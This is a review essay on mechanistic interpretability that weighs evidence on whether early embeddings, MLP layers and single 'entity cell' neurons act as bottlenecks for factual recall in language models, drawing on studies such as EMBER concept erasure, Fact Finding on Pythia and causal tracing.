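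The resulting SAEs matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents, and reached the ordinary SAEs' final accuracy 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5% of their latents fired strongly on any single token. For one type of SAE, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 in a blind rating of 20 latents per SAE, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). Dooms and Wilhelm rightly call this rating preliminary. The gains in reconstruction are better supported because they appeared in layers 5 to 11 of GPT-2 Small and in three layers of Pythia 1.4B, although the Pythia SAEs had little training.

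So an ordinary latent labeled "penguin" may be little more than the token's row in the table, even two thirds of the way through the model. If the SAE reconstructs the residual stream, ablating the latent may also subtract part of the original embedding. An easy check is to run the token alone and see whether the latent fires about as strongly as it does in real text. Dooms and Wilhelm call such latents "uninteresting", which makes sense if the aim is to find what a model computes from context. But the model may still depend on them, and deleting features tied to one token can have large effects.

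### Erasing a concept from the embeddings

If much of a concept is already in its token embeddings, editing only the MLPs should leave some of it in the model. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested this on concept erasure, which aims to change a model's weights so that it loses its knowledge of, say, Harry Potter and keeps everything else. Existing methods mostly edit MLP layers. The paper's new method, EMBER ("embedding erasure"), edits the embeddings and can be combined with those methods.

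EMBER starts with 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the concept and 300 from elsewhere in Wikipedia. It collects the embeddings of all their tokens in a matrix and factors it as $E^\top \approx ZY$, much as Shafran and colleagues factored MLP activations. Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a direction in embedding space, and $Y_{i,t}$ is its coefficient in the embedding of token $t$. EMBER keeps only the largest 1% of each direction's coefficients, so each direction applies to only a small set of tokens. It uses 100 directions for Gemma 2 2B and 200 for Llama 3.1 8B.

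To find the directions that belong to the concept, EMBER computes

$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{average of } |Y_{i,t}| \text{ over tokens found only in the concept sentences}}{\text{average of } |Y_{i,t}| \text{ over tokens found only in the other sentences}}$$

and keeps those with $\rho_i$ above 2. A language model then describes each surviving group of tokens without being told the concept, and a second query asks whether the description fits. Few directions pass: 1.7 per concept on average in Gemma and 2.6 in Llama. For Harry Potter in Gemma there was just one, which grouped names such as "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Hermione". (A public SAE trained on ordinary text activations found broader themes instead, such as magic and witchcraft, and was much less useful for erasure.)

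Finally, EMBER subtracts the chosen directions from the embeddings of the concept's tokens:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}_C} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_C$ is the set of chosen directions and $\delta$ is the strength of the edit. The edit affects at most 86 tokens for any concept in Gemma and 174 in Llama, or 0.03% and 0.14% of their vocabularies. These few tokens include many of the words that make a text recognisably about Harry Potter.

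Suslik and colleagues tried EMBER on 18 concepts, from baseball to World War II. They also tried two simpler edits on the same tokens: adding random noise, and replacing each embedding with the vocabulary's average embedding. The table gives the percentage of questions about the concept that the models still answered correctly. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

| Edit to the embeddings | Gemma, multiple choice | Llama, multiple choice | Gemma, open-ended | Llama, open-ended |
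|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 84.4 | 52.3 | 67.1 |
| Random noise | 62.2 | 76.9 | 30.7 | 47.4 |
| Average embedding | 62.8 | 69.6 | 29.6 | 40.9 |
| EMBER | 49.4 | 45.8 | 25.3 | 35.8 |

The third row is the most informative for a bottleneck claim. Replacing an embedding with the average, a mean ablation, deletes everything specific to the token, including its contribution to the concept. Yet on multiple-choice questions, both models kept at least three quarters of their advantage over guessing, evidently by using the other words in the question and the answer options. On open-ended questions they lost more, but still kept more than half of their correct answers.

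EMBER leaves most of each embedding in place but does more damage than deleting all of it. Suslik and colleagues conclude that an effective edit must target the right direction. But it's hard to see how removing part of an embedding could hurt more than removing all of it, unless the edit also adds something misleading. The values of $\delta$ suggest that it does. At $\delta = 1$, EMBER subtracts exactly what the factorization attributes to the concept. Suslik and colleagues chose $\delta$ separately for each concept from values as high as 200, and in Gemma the erasure strengthened rapidly up to about 50. At that strength the edit would reverse the concept's component, much as negative ablation does to a neuron, and make it many times larger. The factorization may recover too little of the component, which would justify some of the excess, but a factor of 50 seems far too large for that to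 be the whole explanation.

### Embeddings and relearning

The case for editing embeddings is stronger when EMBER is combined with methods that edit MLPs. The study used four, but its main results leave out PISCES, which is designed to suppress open-ended answers. Of the other three, RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for concept texts towards random ones, and CRISP trains the model to suppress SAE latents that fire on such texts. The third finds groups of MLP neurons by factorization and removes their directions from the weights. Adding EMBER to these three methods lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the concept by 8.1 points on average. It also preserved more knowledge of related topics, probably because the MLP edits could be gentler. In open-ended answers, the benefit was mostly that related knowledge was better preserved. Adding EMBER to CRISP on Gemma raised accuracy on related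 topics from 42% to 69%, but it also raised accuracy on the erased concept from 2% to 10%.

Adding EMBER helped most against relearning. Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model on passages about the erased concept that didn't contain the answers to the test questions. If accuracy recovers, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. On Llama, RMU left accuracy at 23%, roughly chance, with or without EMBER. After relearning, accuracy rose to 70% with RMU alone and 47% with both edits. For CRISP, the corresponding figures were 76% and 52%. The third method combined with EMBER regained only 6 points, reaching 35%.

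Suslik and colleagues therefore call the embedding layer "a critical bottleneck" for concept erasure. In context, the phrase means that leaving the embeddings unedited limits how durable an MLP-only erasure can be. The RMU result supports this well because the two models started from the same accuracy. The results with average embeddings contradict a stronger reading, that the concept's whole influence passes through the embeddings of a few telltale tokens.

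It is also unclear whether EMBER removes knowledge or makes the tokens hard for the model to read. Some of the edited models' replies suggest the second explanation. After one combined edit, Gemma answered "Who is Hermione?" by asking for more context and saying that "Who is" is a very general question, as if the name weren't there. After another, when asked to explain the concept of a ghost, it discussed the word "a". Suslik and colleagues also acknowledge that an edit to English tokens wouldn't suppress the concept when a user asks about it in another language. If the model can still answer in French, the knowledge is intact and the edit has blocked one way of reaching it.

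To measure the side effects, they had a language model write prompts that used each edited token in an unrelated context and then judge whether the erasure had changed the answer. The damage was mostly to tokens that rarely occur outside the concept. After they erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model still described the scent of a rose correctly, but it discussed a style of music when asked to define "romance" and got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic movie. Methods that edited only the MLPs showed the same pattern, so the embeddings can't be the only cause.

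Tokens with several uses fared better. With Harry Potter erased, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry. It could also still identify the Roman emperor Septimius Severus, despite the edit to "Severus", which is also the name of a character in the books. In both cases a neighbouring word identifies the person, and a table of single tokens cannot combine the two words.

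## How do early MLPs turn a name of several tokens into one representation?

Names depend on neighbouring tokens more than most words do. "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, and only the pair identifies the basketball player. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) traced how one model gets from such a pair to a fact about the person. They wanted to explain the computation neuron by neuron. By their own account they mostly failed, but they narrowed the process down to a few early MLPs, which makes their study a good test case for bottleneck claims about named entities.

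### From a name to a sport

The model was Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers (the study counts them from zero). The Google DeepMind team gave it prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by an example about Tiger Woods and golf. They kept 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This filter lets in some lucky guesses. For 1,000 athletes whose sport the model hadn't learned, random guesses would be correct about 333 times. The 50% threshold reduces the problem, since a model that is guessing would tend to spread its probability over all three sports.

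The team used path patching to replace each component's direct contribution to the output with its value from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. Only a few components mattered, including some attention heads that mostly attended to the last token of the name, so the sport had to be present at that token already. The most important head was in layer 16. Its weights and the unembedding matrix together define a linear classifier for the three sports. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with this classifier reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

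The same classifier also works on earlier layers. It was right for about 90% of athletes by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. To find out which parts of the early layers it needed, the team removed them step by step:

- Without the text before the name, accuracy dropped a little. The model looks up the sport whenever it reads the name, even if nothing has suggested that sport is relevant.
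- Mean ablation of all attention from layer 2 onwards also did little harm, whereas ablating attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. So the first two attention layers bring the name's tokens together, and the MLPs that follow can work at the last token alone.
- With both simplifications in place, accuracy was 85% if the process stopped at layer 6 and up to 94% if it included later MLPs.
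- Mean ablation of MLP 1 lowered the 85% to 81%. That leaves MLP 0, which in Pythia is just a lookup table.

For athletes whose names have just two tokens, the team could also fix the attention patterns. The input to MLP 2 then becomes a sum:

$$x = E_{\text{first}}(\text{Michael}) + E_{\text{last}}(\text{Jordan}) + c$$

Here $E_{\text{first}}$ and $E_{\text{last}}$ are tables with one vector for each vocabulary item, and $c$ is a constant. The tables use different directions in the residual stream, so the model can distinguish "Duncan" as a first name from "Duncan" as a surname. MLPs 2 to 6 turn $x$ into a vector from which the sport can be extracted with the linear classifier. This reduced model gives the correct sport for 86% of the two-token athletes.

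Guessing would give 33% accuracy, and a probe trained on $x$ itself reaches about 50%, probably because some tokens are nearly unique to one athlete. The five MLPs clearly account for most of the reduced model's improvement over guessing. This is good evidence that the early block is sufficient, or nearly so, to make the sport readable, but the evidence that it is necessary is weaker. The reduced model fails on about one in seven athletes whom the full model gets right, and accuracy kept rising in the version with later MLPs. The team believes that these later MLPs only strengthen an existing sport signal, but a layer that strengthens a weak signal might also compensate for damage to the early block.

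The team chose the block's last layer partly for convenience. Accuracy rose fairly continuously as they added layers, and they say they could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15, although the gains slow after about layer 5.

### Inside the five MLPs

The MLPs are needed because no linear readout of $x$ could be reliable. Suppose that a later layer computes a linear score $s$ for "plays basketball". Since $x$ is a sum of a first-name part and a surname part, the scores must satisfy

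$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If both real players score above zero, at least one of the two invented players does too. To avoid this, the model has to compute something like a logical AND of the two names.

Google DeepMind tested two hypotheses about how early MLPs combine the tokens of a name. The first, "single-step detokenization", is that individual neurons compute an AND directly from the name tokens. For example, if $m$ is 1 when the first name is Michael and $j$ is 1 when the surname is Jordan, and both are otherwise 0, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(m + j - 1)$ is positive only for Michael Jordan. The hypothesis assumes that each neuron responds to many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons, since using one neuron per athlete would be wasteful. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also fire on "Tim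 Jordan", but the errors of different neurons would tend to cancel out while their correct contributions added up.

This hypothesis makes three predictions, and all of them failed.

The hypothesis implies that the five MLPs work in parallel, with none needing another's output. To test this, the team mean-ablated the path between each pair of MLPs, leaving each MLP's direct contribution to the later attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially for paths that start at MLP 2. This suggests that the later MLPs use MLP 2's output, but the team point out that MLP 2 might instead change every token's vector in a fixed way that the later MLPs have adapted to during training. Mean ablation would then reduce performance even if MLP 2 computed nothing important about the combination of names.

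It also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, since recognising the name is the same task whatever the question. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, ablated the neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 one at a time, and compared the effects across facts. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year he entered the NBA draft and a year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. The test covered only one athlete, and ablating single neurons can miss those whose role other neurons can fill. Still, the result is evidence against a single access point to all of Pythia's stored facts about him, such as the entity cells that Yona and colleagues propose in other models.

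The last prediction is that the neurons that write the sport to the layer-16 head also compute the AND themselves. For a number $f$ computed from a name, such as a neuron's activation, the team defined the non-linear excess as

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) - f(\text{other Jordans}) - f(\text{other Michaels}) + f(\text{all others})$$

where each term after the first is an average. The excess is 0 if $f$ merely adds up contributions from the two names, 1 for an AND gate and −1 for an OR gate. The team measured how much of it arises inside the activation functions of the neurons that write directly to the head. The median share was about 23%, so these neurons mostly pass on combinations that earlier neurons have already computed. The team are cautious about this experiment because it takes differences of differences and involved many subjective choices.

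The second hypothesis is "hash and lookup". A hash function turns similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. The first MLPs might do this to names, so that "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" no longer resemble each other and later MLPs could look up the sport without confusing the two. If the first stage only hashes, it should contain no information about sports and should process famous and invented names alike. But a probe for the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5, and MLP outputs were larger for known names than for unknown ones, even in MLP 1.

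A weaker version of the hypothesis, partial hashing, is consistent with the evidence. The team swapped the surnames of two athletes and measured how far the MLP outputs departed from the equation above, on a scale where 0 means that the outputs still add up and 1 means that the swapped names are as unrelated to the originals as any other invented names. Most of the five MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7, whereas MLPs with shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4. Training has evidently made these layers better at separating names that share a token. But the team admit that partial hashing is extremely hard to disprove, which limits how much it explains.

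The study did find one notable neuron, number 6045 in layer 5. It tends to fire more strongly on baseball players than on other athletes, and its output counts toward "baseball" in the layer-16 head. Fixing the neuron at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. Zero ablation raised the loss to 0.559 (about 57%). That increase is more than three times as large, and much of it probably comes from giving the neuron an unusual value. With either method, "baseball" normally remains the most likely answer, so the neuron contributes to the concept but isn't a bottleneck for it. The neuron doesn't seem to be specific to baseball either, since it also fires on some text about cricket and on the word "External" in "External Links".

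### A multi-token embedding

Nanda and colleagues conclude that early MLPs act as a "multi-token embedding". The early layers assign a vector to each familiar name, at the position of its last token, much as the embedding table does for single tokens. Later layers can then extract attributes such as the person's sport with linear operations.

They also suspect that there is little further structure to find inside these MLPs. The name "Tim Duncan" gives almost no clue that he plays basketball, so the model has to memorise the connection, and knowing George Brett's sport doesn't help. A network that learns thousands of unrelated pairs has no particular reason to use intermediate steps that a person could understand. This guess is plausible, but failing to find structure is limited evidence that none exists. The study used 1,500 facts to try to explain the behaviour of about 50,000 neurons,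 most of which presumably do other things as well.

If the guess is right, the vector at the last name token is the best candidate for a bottleneck, even if no single neuron that helps build it is essential.

Besides producing multi-token embeddings, early layers take in some distant context from the start, though they concentrate on nearby text. Google DeepMind cut ordinary text down to its last five tokens and compared the residual stream at the final token with its value in the full text. The two were much more similar in early layers than in later ones, but never identical, and the similarity declined gradually up to about layer 10. Tokens made of letters, which include word pieces, were affected least by the cut in the first layer, while punctuation and common words like "the" were affected more.

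Work by Kaplan and colleagues (2024) suggests that models assemble split words in a similar way. Their probe distinguished real words from shuffled pieces. They also took the internal vector at a word's last piece and fed it to the model as an input embedding. The model could treat this vector as the complete word, even though it had never received such an input in training. This is a good test of whether the vector alone is enough to represent the word, because the original pieces are absent.

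In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B to identify the current token and the tokens just before it from the vector at one position. At the last token of a multi-token word or a named entity, the probes' accuracy fell rapidly in the early layers, which suggests that the model erases this information. Such erasure would make a bottleneck more likely, because the token's embedding could no longer bypass an early MLP. Some of the embedding may still get past, since a probe can miss information that the model still uses. Later attention heads can also still read the earlier tokens at their own positions.

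### One layer or a block of layers

Work on factual recall once encouraged the idea that a fact has a specific location. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers add noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which stops the model from giving the correct answer, and then restore one internal activation at a time. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer is called the indirect effect of that activation. (The indirect effect used to measure self-repair is a different quantity.) In GPT models, MLPs in the early to middle layers had large indirect effects at the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues then built a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one such MLP.

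Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the location given by causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little. This makes sense if an edit can add a signal strong enough to override the old fact, wherever it was stored. The result undermines successful editing as evidence of where a model stores a fact. It casts less doubt on causal tracing as a measure of which activations can restore an answer.

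Another weakness of causal tracing is that when researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, the resulting peak may not belong to any single layer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) demonstrates this in a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides, whereas the models discussed so far use only the words to the left. Guo and colleagues hid both the subject and the answer of a factual sentence, restored parts of the computation at the subject's position, and measured what share of the lost probability came back.

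With windows of ten layers, the model LLaDA-8B seemed to have two important regions, layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25. Restoring the layers one at a time gave a very different picture. Only the attention in layer 0 had a large effect, and no single MLP went much above 0.03. Combinations of early components produced the following results:

| Restored at the subject's position | Share of the lost probability recovered |
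|---|---|
| Any single MLP layer | at most about 0.03 |
| MLP 0 | −0.015 |
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLPs 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

If the eight MLPs had independent effects, they would recover at most about 0.24. Together they recover 0.781, more than three times as much, so the block is close to sufficient even though each MLP recovers almost nothing by itself. Guo and colleagues describe the early block as sufficient "jointly, but only jointly", which fits the individual MLPs better than the attention layer. The separate effects of layer-0 attention and the eight MLPs add up to 1.019, slightly more than their combined effect. Some overlap is expected, because the restored MLP outputs come from a run in which layer-0 attention had already acted. The 0.781 therefore doesn't mean that the MLPs could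 recover the fact without that attention layer.

The second region, layers 18 to 25, turned out to carry the fact rather than retrieve it. When Guo and colleagues restored only the MLPs in this region, they recovered 0.207, against 0.917 for the MLPs in layers 0 to 8. Fully restoring the early layers recovered only 0.019 when they held the later region at its corrupted values. Blocking the early layers made no difference when they restored the later ones, presumably because the restored stream already contained the fact.

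These experiments all test sufficiency. They show that a clean early block can bring a fact back, which doesn't prove that the model would lose the fact if only that block were damaged. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* comes closer to testing necessity, though for prediction in general. When Lad and colleagues deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy, but changes to the early and final layers did the most harm. These changes disturb attention as well as the MLPs and affect every token, so they can't isolate the recall of facts.

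The details may also not carry over from diffusion models to ordinary ones. In LLaDA-8B, the attention in layer 0 does relatively little to join the parts of a name. Guo and colleagues found that 84% of the attention layer's effect remained when the subject's tokens could attend only to the words that express the relation (such as "plays the sport of"), compared with 21% when they could attend only to one another. The early MLPs thus receive a mixture of the name and the relation. Pythia can't form that mixture at the name in the athlete prompts, because "plays the sport of" comes after it. A second diffusion model, Dream-7B, showed the same broad pattern of strong early attention followed by early MLPs.

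### Differences between models

Left-to-right models also differ from one another. Choe and colleagues applied causal tracing to 17 of them, using 100 facts the models could recall. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs at the last token of the subject had the largest effects. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers had the largest effects. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store much of their factual knowledge in early attention.

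Their second experiment doesn't fit this conclusion well. They restored the residual stream but held either attention or the MLP at its corrupted value in the layers where its effect was most concentrated, so the restoration couldn't act through that component in those layers. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | Loss with MLP severed | Loss with attention severed |
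|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |

By this measure, all four models depend mainly on their MLPs. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention because information can route around a blocked attention layer. They may well be right, but a layer that information can bypass is not a bottleneck. A simpler reading of both results is that early attention in Qwen supplies information the early MLPs need. Similarly, ablating the first two attention layers in Pythia was catastrophic even though the MLPs did the lookup.

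In a third test, which they prefer, Choe and colleagues set the output of attention or of the MLPs to zero across five consecutive layers at the last subject token. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing early attention substantially lowered this count in the Qwen model and the Qwen-based DeepSeek model. This shows that attention matters for building the subject's representation, but not whether attention stores facts or delivers the input that retrieves them. Zeroing five layers at once may also do damage unrelated to the subject.

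Qwen showed the same pattern for subjects with only one token, which complicates the idea that its early attention mainly gathers the pieces of a name. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP size, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the difference. The pattern varied even within model families. For example, early attention had a strong effect in GPT-2 Large, and the test with zeroed layers pointed to attention in Llama 3.2-3B but to MLPs in Llama 3.1-8B.

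*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) provides some evidence that early MLPs matter in a Qwen model. Paraselli and colleagues gave models that accept both text and images a false statement about a person, building or artwork the model had already learned something about, then asked a question about that entity, which appeared either by name or in a picture. They ablated the MLPs at the entity's position in windows of five layers and measured how strongly the model still favored its learned answer over the false one. For pictures, early windows had the largest effect in the Qwen and Gemma models, while in Ministral the effect was concentrated in layers 9 to 14.

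The same ablations had much less effect when the entity appeared by name, probably because the false statement had already suppressed the MLPs. When Paraselli and colleagues stopped the name's tokens from attending to that statement, the models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. Restoring the MLP outputs to their values from the normal run removed most of this shift, so it must have come mostly through the MLPs.

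The lookup at a name depends more on context than the athlete study suggests. In that study, the text before the name gave an example about another athlete and didn't contradict what the model had learned. Paraselli and colleagues found that the early MLPs contribute much less to the answer when the text does contradict it, so ablating them on such prompts could miss a block that the model relies on when it has to answer from memory.

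## Can one early neuron give access to what a model knows about a person or place?

In Pythia, different facts about Michael Jordan depended on different neurons, so Google DeepMind found no single neuron that gave the model access to everything it knew about him. But Yona and colleagues searched other models and claim that many people, places and films have an "entity cell" in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An entity cell is a single MLP neuron that gives the model access to what it knows about the entity. It is nearly always in the first six of the model's 28 layers, though the facts themselves may be stored in many later components. If the claim holds, these neurons are about as narrow as early bottlenecks can be.

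The idea goes back to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. In 2005, researchers reported human brain cells that respond to different pictures of one person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in some cases also to the person's written name. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) recounts that the scientist who found them never thought the brain had only one such cell per concept, because then his chance of finding it would have been close to zero. This argument doesn't apply to language models, where researchers can record every neuron (Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 in its MLPs). But an exhaustive search always ranks some neuron first, whether or not it is special.

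### Knowledge neurons

An earlier claim of this kind was about single facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by raising its activation $w$ from 0 to its actual value $\bar w$ and adding up the effect on $P$, the probability of the right answer:

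$$\text{score} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(t\,\bar w)}{\partial w}\,dt = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

Ordinary calculus shows that the score, as defined, equals the drop in the right answer's probability when that neuron alone is set to zero. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum and recurred across most rewordings of the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the topmost layers. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing a comparison set, chosen for high activation, lowered it by only 1.5%.

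Some drop was expected because the method selects neurons for this effect. The size of the drop is more informative, and most of the probability remains after it.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. In sentences like "Carl cures those horses", it identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made BERT less likely to use plural words such as "several". It also reduced the likelihood of "scattered", which tends to appear before plural nouns but can go with singular ones. The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Zeroing these neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of sentences. For facts, the paper cites an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded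 between 1.7% and 48% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

They found similar weaknesses in the editing method of Meng and colleagues, which rewrites an MLP's weights. After one edit, GPT-2 XL said that the capital of Canada was Rome, but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Whether to call these patterns "knowledge" seems partly a matter of definition, but the experiments show that the effects were small and depended on the wording.

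The critique doesn't transfer directly to entity cells. Dai and colleagues looked at the position of the blank, where the answer is due, and mostly found neurons near the output. Such neurons may only boost an answer that earlier layers have already found. *Darkness Visible* (2026) takes a similar view of the layer 11 MLP in its model, describing it as a check on whether the current prediction needs correcting. On factual prompts, that layer's neurons added together produced the answer only 11% of the time, even when the context left few possibilities. Entity cells, by contrast, are in early layers at the position of the name, and the search for them holds the entity fixed while varying the question about it.

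### Finding a candidate

Yona and colleagues give the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and record the activation $a$ of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They standardise each activation using the neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ at the final tokens of 399 generic prompts:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{(\text{standard deviation of } z) + \epsilon}$$

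Both averages in $S$ run over the prompts about the entity, and $\epsilon$, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. The stability score $S$ is high for a neuron whose activation at the name is far from normal and nearly the same across these prompts. Because of the square, a strongly negative activation counts as much as an equally strong positive one. The neuron with the highest $S$ is the candidate entity cell.

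The list of templates has 100 attributes, but the study used only two prompts per entity, which makes the standard deviation very unreliable. Suppose one neuron has $z$ values of 20 and 21, and another has 3.00 and 3.01. The first is far more active, but it scores about 840 and the second scores about 1,800. A neuron can therefore rank highest because its two values happen to be close. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using two prompts can make individual results unstable.

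The generic prompts are a weak comparison too. One of them, "The Eiffel Tower is located in", ends on the token "in", so a neuron that fires on any city would also look unusual. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a 2026 study of Polish language models, adds that activations at the end of a name partly reflect how rare its tokens are, regardless of what the model knows. Still, the search found 197 different neurons for 200 entities, which is hard to explain unless most of them are quite selective.

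Of the 200 candidates, 198 were in layers 0 to 5. The other two were for "Power" (layer 22) and "Saw" (layer 27). Yona and colleagues say that the architecture doesn't impose this pattern, since the search covered all 28 layers. The score may still favour early layers, because the prompts differ only in a word before the name, and earlier text affects the vector at a name less in early layers than in later ones. Early neurons can therefore more easily have a small standard deviation. This can't fully explain the pattern, because the same score found candidates across a wider range of layers, and in deeper ones, in models outside the Qwen family.

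### Reversing the neuron

To test whether a candidate neuron matters, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor $\alpha$, which they lowered from 1 to −3. They scored recall by comparing the log-probability of the right answer with its log-probability when an unfamiliar name replaced the entity. For Barack Obama, the candidate was neuron 10941 in layer 2. At $\alpha = -3$, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump, the control, fell only to 0.996.

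Yona and colleagues present this as evidence of necessity, but setting $\alpha = -3$ changes the residual stream four times as much as removing the neuron would. Qwen's MLPs are gated, so their activations can be negative in normal use, but that doesn't mean this value is normal for this neuron. The part of the sweep near $\alpha = 0$ is a better test of necessity.

The control is also less demanding than it looks. If a neuron is nearly inactive on "Trump", multiplying its activation by −3 leaves it nearly inactive, so recall about Trump can hardly change. The 0.996 mostly confirms that the neuron is selective, which the search was designed to ensure. Reversing other neurons that fire strongly on "Obama" would be more informative. If many of them reduced recall about Obama by a similar amount, the top-ranked neuron would be only one of many contributors.

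Another useful control is to replace the neuron's value with its value for a different entity. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zeroing a set of 12 neurons reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27% on multiple-choice questions about capitals, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with those from a question about a different capital had practically no effect. The neurons were nearly constant across questions, so they supported the task without carrying any information about which city was correct. The Obama neuron probably isn't constant. Giving it its "Trump" value would test that without pushing it to an extreme, and would show how much the model loses when only the neuron's information about Obama is missing.

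Yona and colleagues call a cell trustworthy if suppressing it causes substantial loss for its own entity without destabilising the model. Of the 200 cells, 131 pass, including 56 of 82 for places and 26 of 48 for people. The cells for some famous entities fail, including those for China, Italy and George Washington.

Their automated checks also include whether the neuron is in an early layer, so the depth of the trustworthy cells isn't separate evidence that entity cells are early. The check can't have mattered much in Qwen2.5-7B, where only two candidates lay outside the first six layers. All 16 candidates in layer 0 failed as well. Many of them have names of several words, such as "Back to the Future" and "Confederate States of America", which a layer-0 neuron may be unable to identify after only one round of attention.

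### Supplying the neuron

The sufficiency test replaces the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". Yona and colleagues first set the vector at X to an average over entities, which tells the model roughly that X is an entity but not which one. They then set the candidate neuron to

$$m + s\,(v - m)$$

where $m$ is its value in the average vector, $v$ is its value when the real name is present, and $s$ is the strength of the injection. An answer counts as correct if its first token is among the model's five most likely next tokens.

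With the real name present, Qwen2.5-7B passed this test on only 109 of 262 questions about the trustworthy entities. On those 109, injecting the right neuron recovered 63.3% of the answers, while the average vector alone and another entity's neuron each recovered 1.8%. Using the top five neurons instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42 of 79.

This is the best evidence in the paper, but Yona and colleagues chose the injection strength $s$ separately for each entity from nine values between 1 and 200, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. Picking the best of nine attempts probably doesn't explain the result by itself. If each attempt had the controls' 1.8% chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed no more than about 17% of the time.

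The greater difficulty is interpreting success at high strength. At $s = 1$, the neuron has the value it takes when the model reads the name, so success would show that its normal contribution is enough. At $s = 200$, the neuron is 200 times as far from its average value as it is when the model reads the name. Success at that strength shows that the neuron writes in a direction that later layers associate with the entity, but many neurons might normally have to write in that direction together. Reporting the success rate for each fixed $s$ would separate these two cases.

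Scoring only the first token can't rule out word association, as Yona and colleagues also mention. A vector that only makes words related to Obama more likely could bring "Michelle" into the top five without the model having retrieved whom he married. Asking many different questions about each entity would help distinguish the two explanations, since the answer should change with the question if the neuron gives access to what the model knows.

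### Other models

The results are much weaker outside Qwen2.5. The table shows how many of the 200 entities had a trustworthy cell and how many of those cells also passed injection with the top five neurons.

| Model | Trustworthy | Also pass injection | Share of all 200 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
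| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

Even OLMo's result is less clear-cut than it looks, because reversing a neuron in that model also affected the control entity. However, the filter may understate the number of usable neurons in these four models, because their candidates tend to lie deeper and the check for early location could have excluded neurons that do affect recall.
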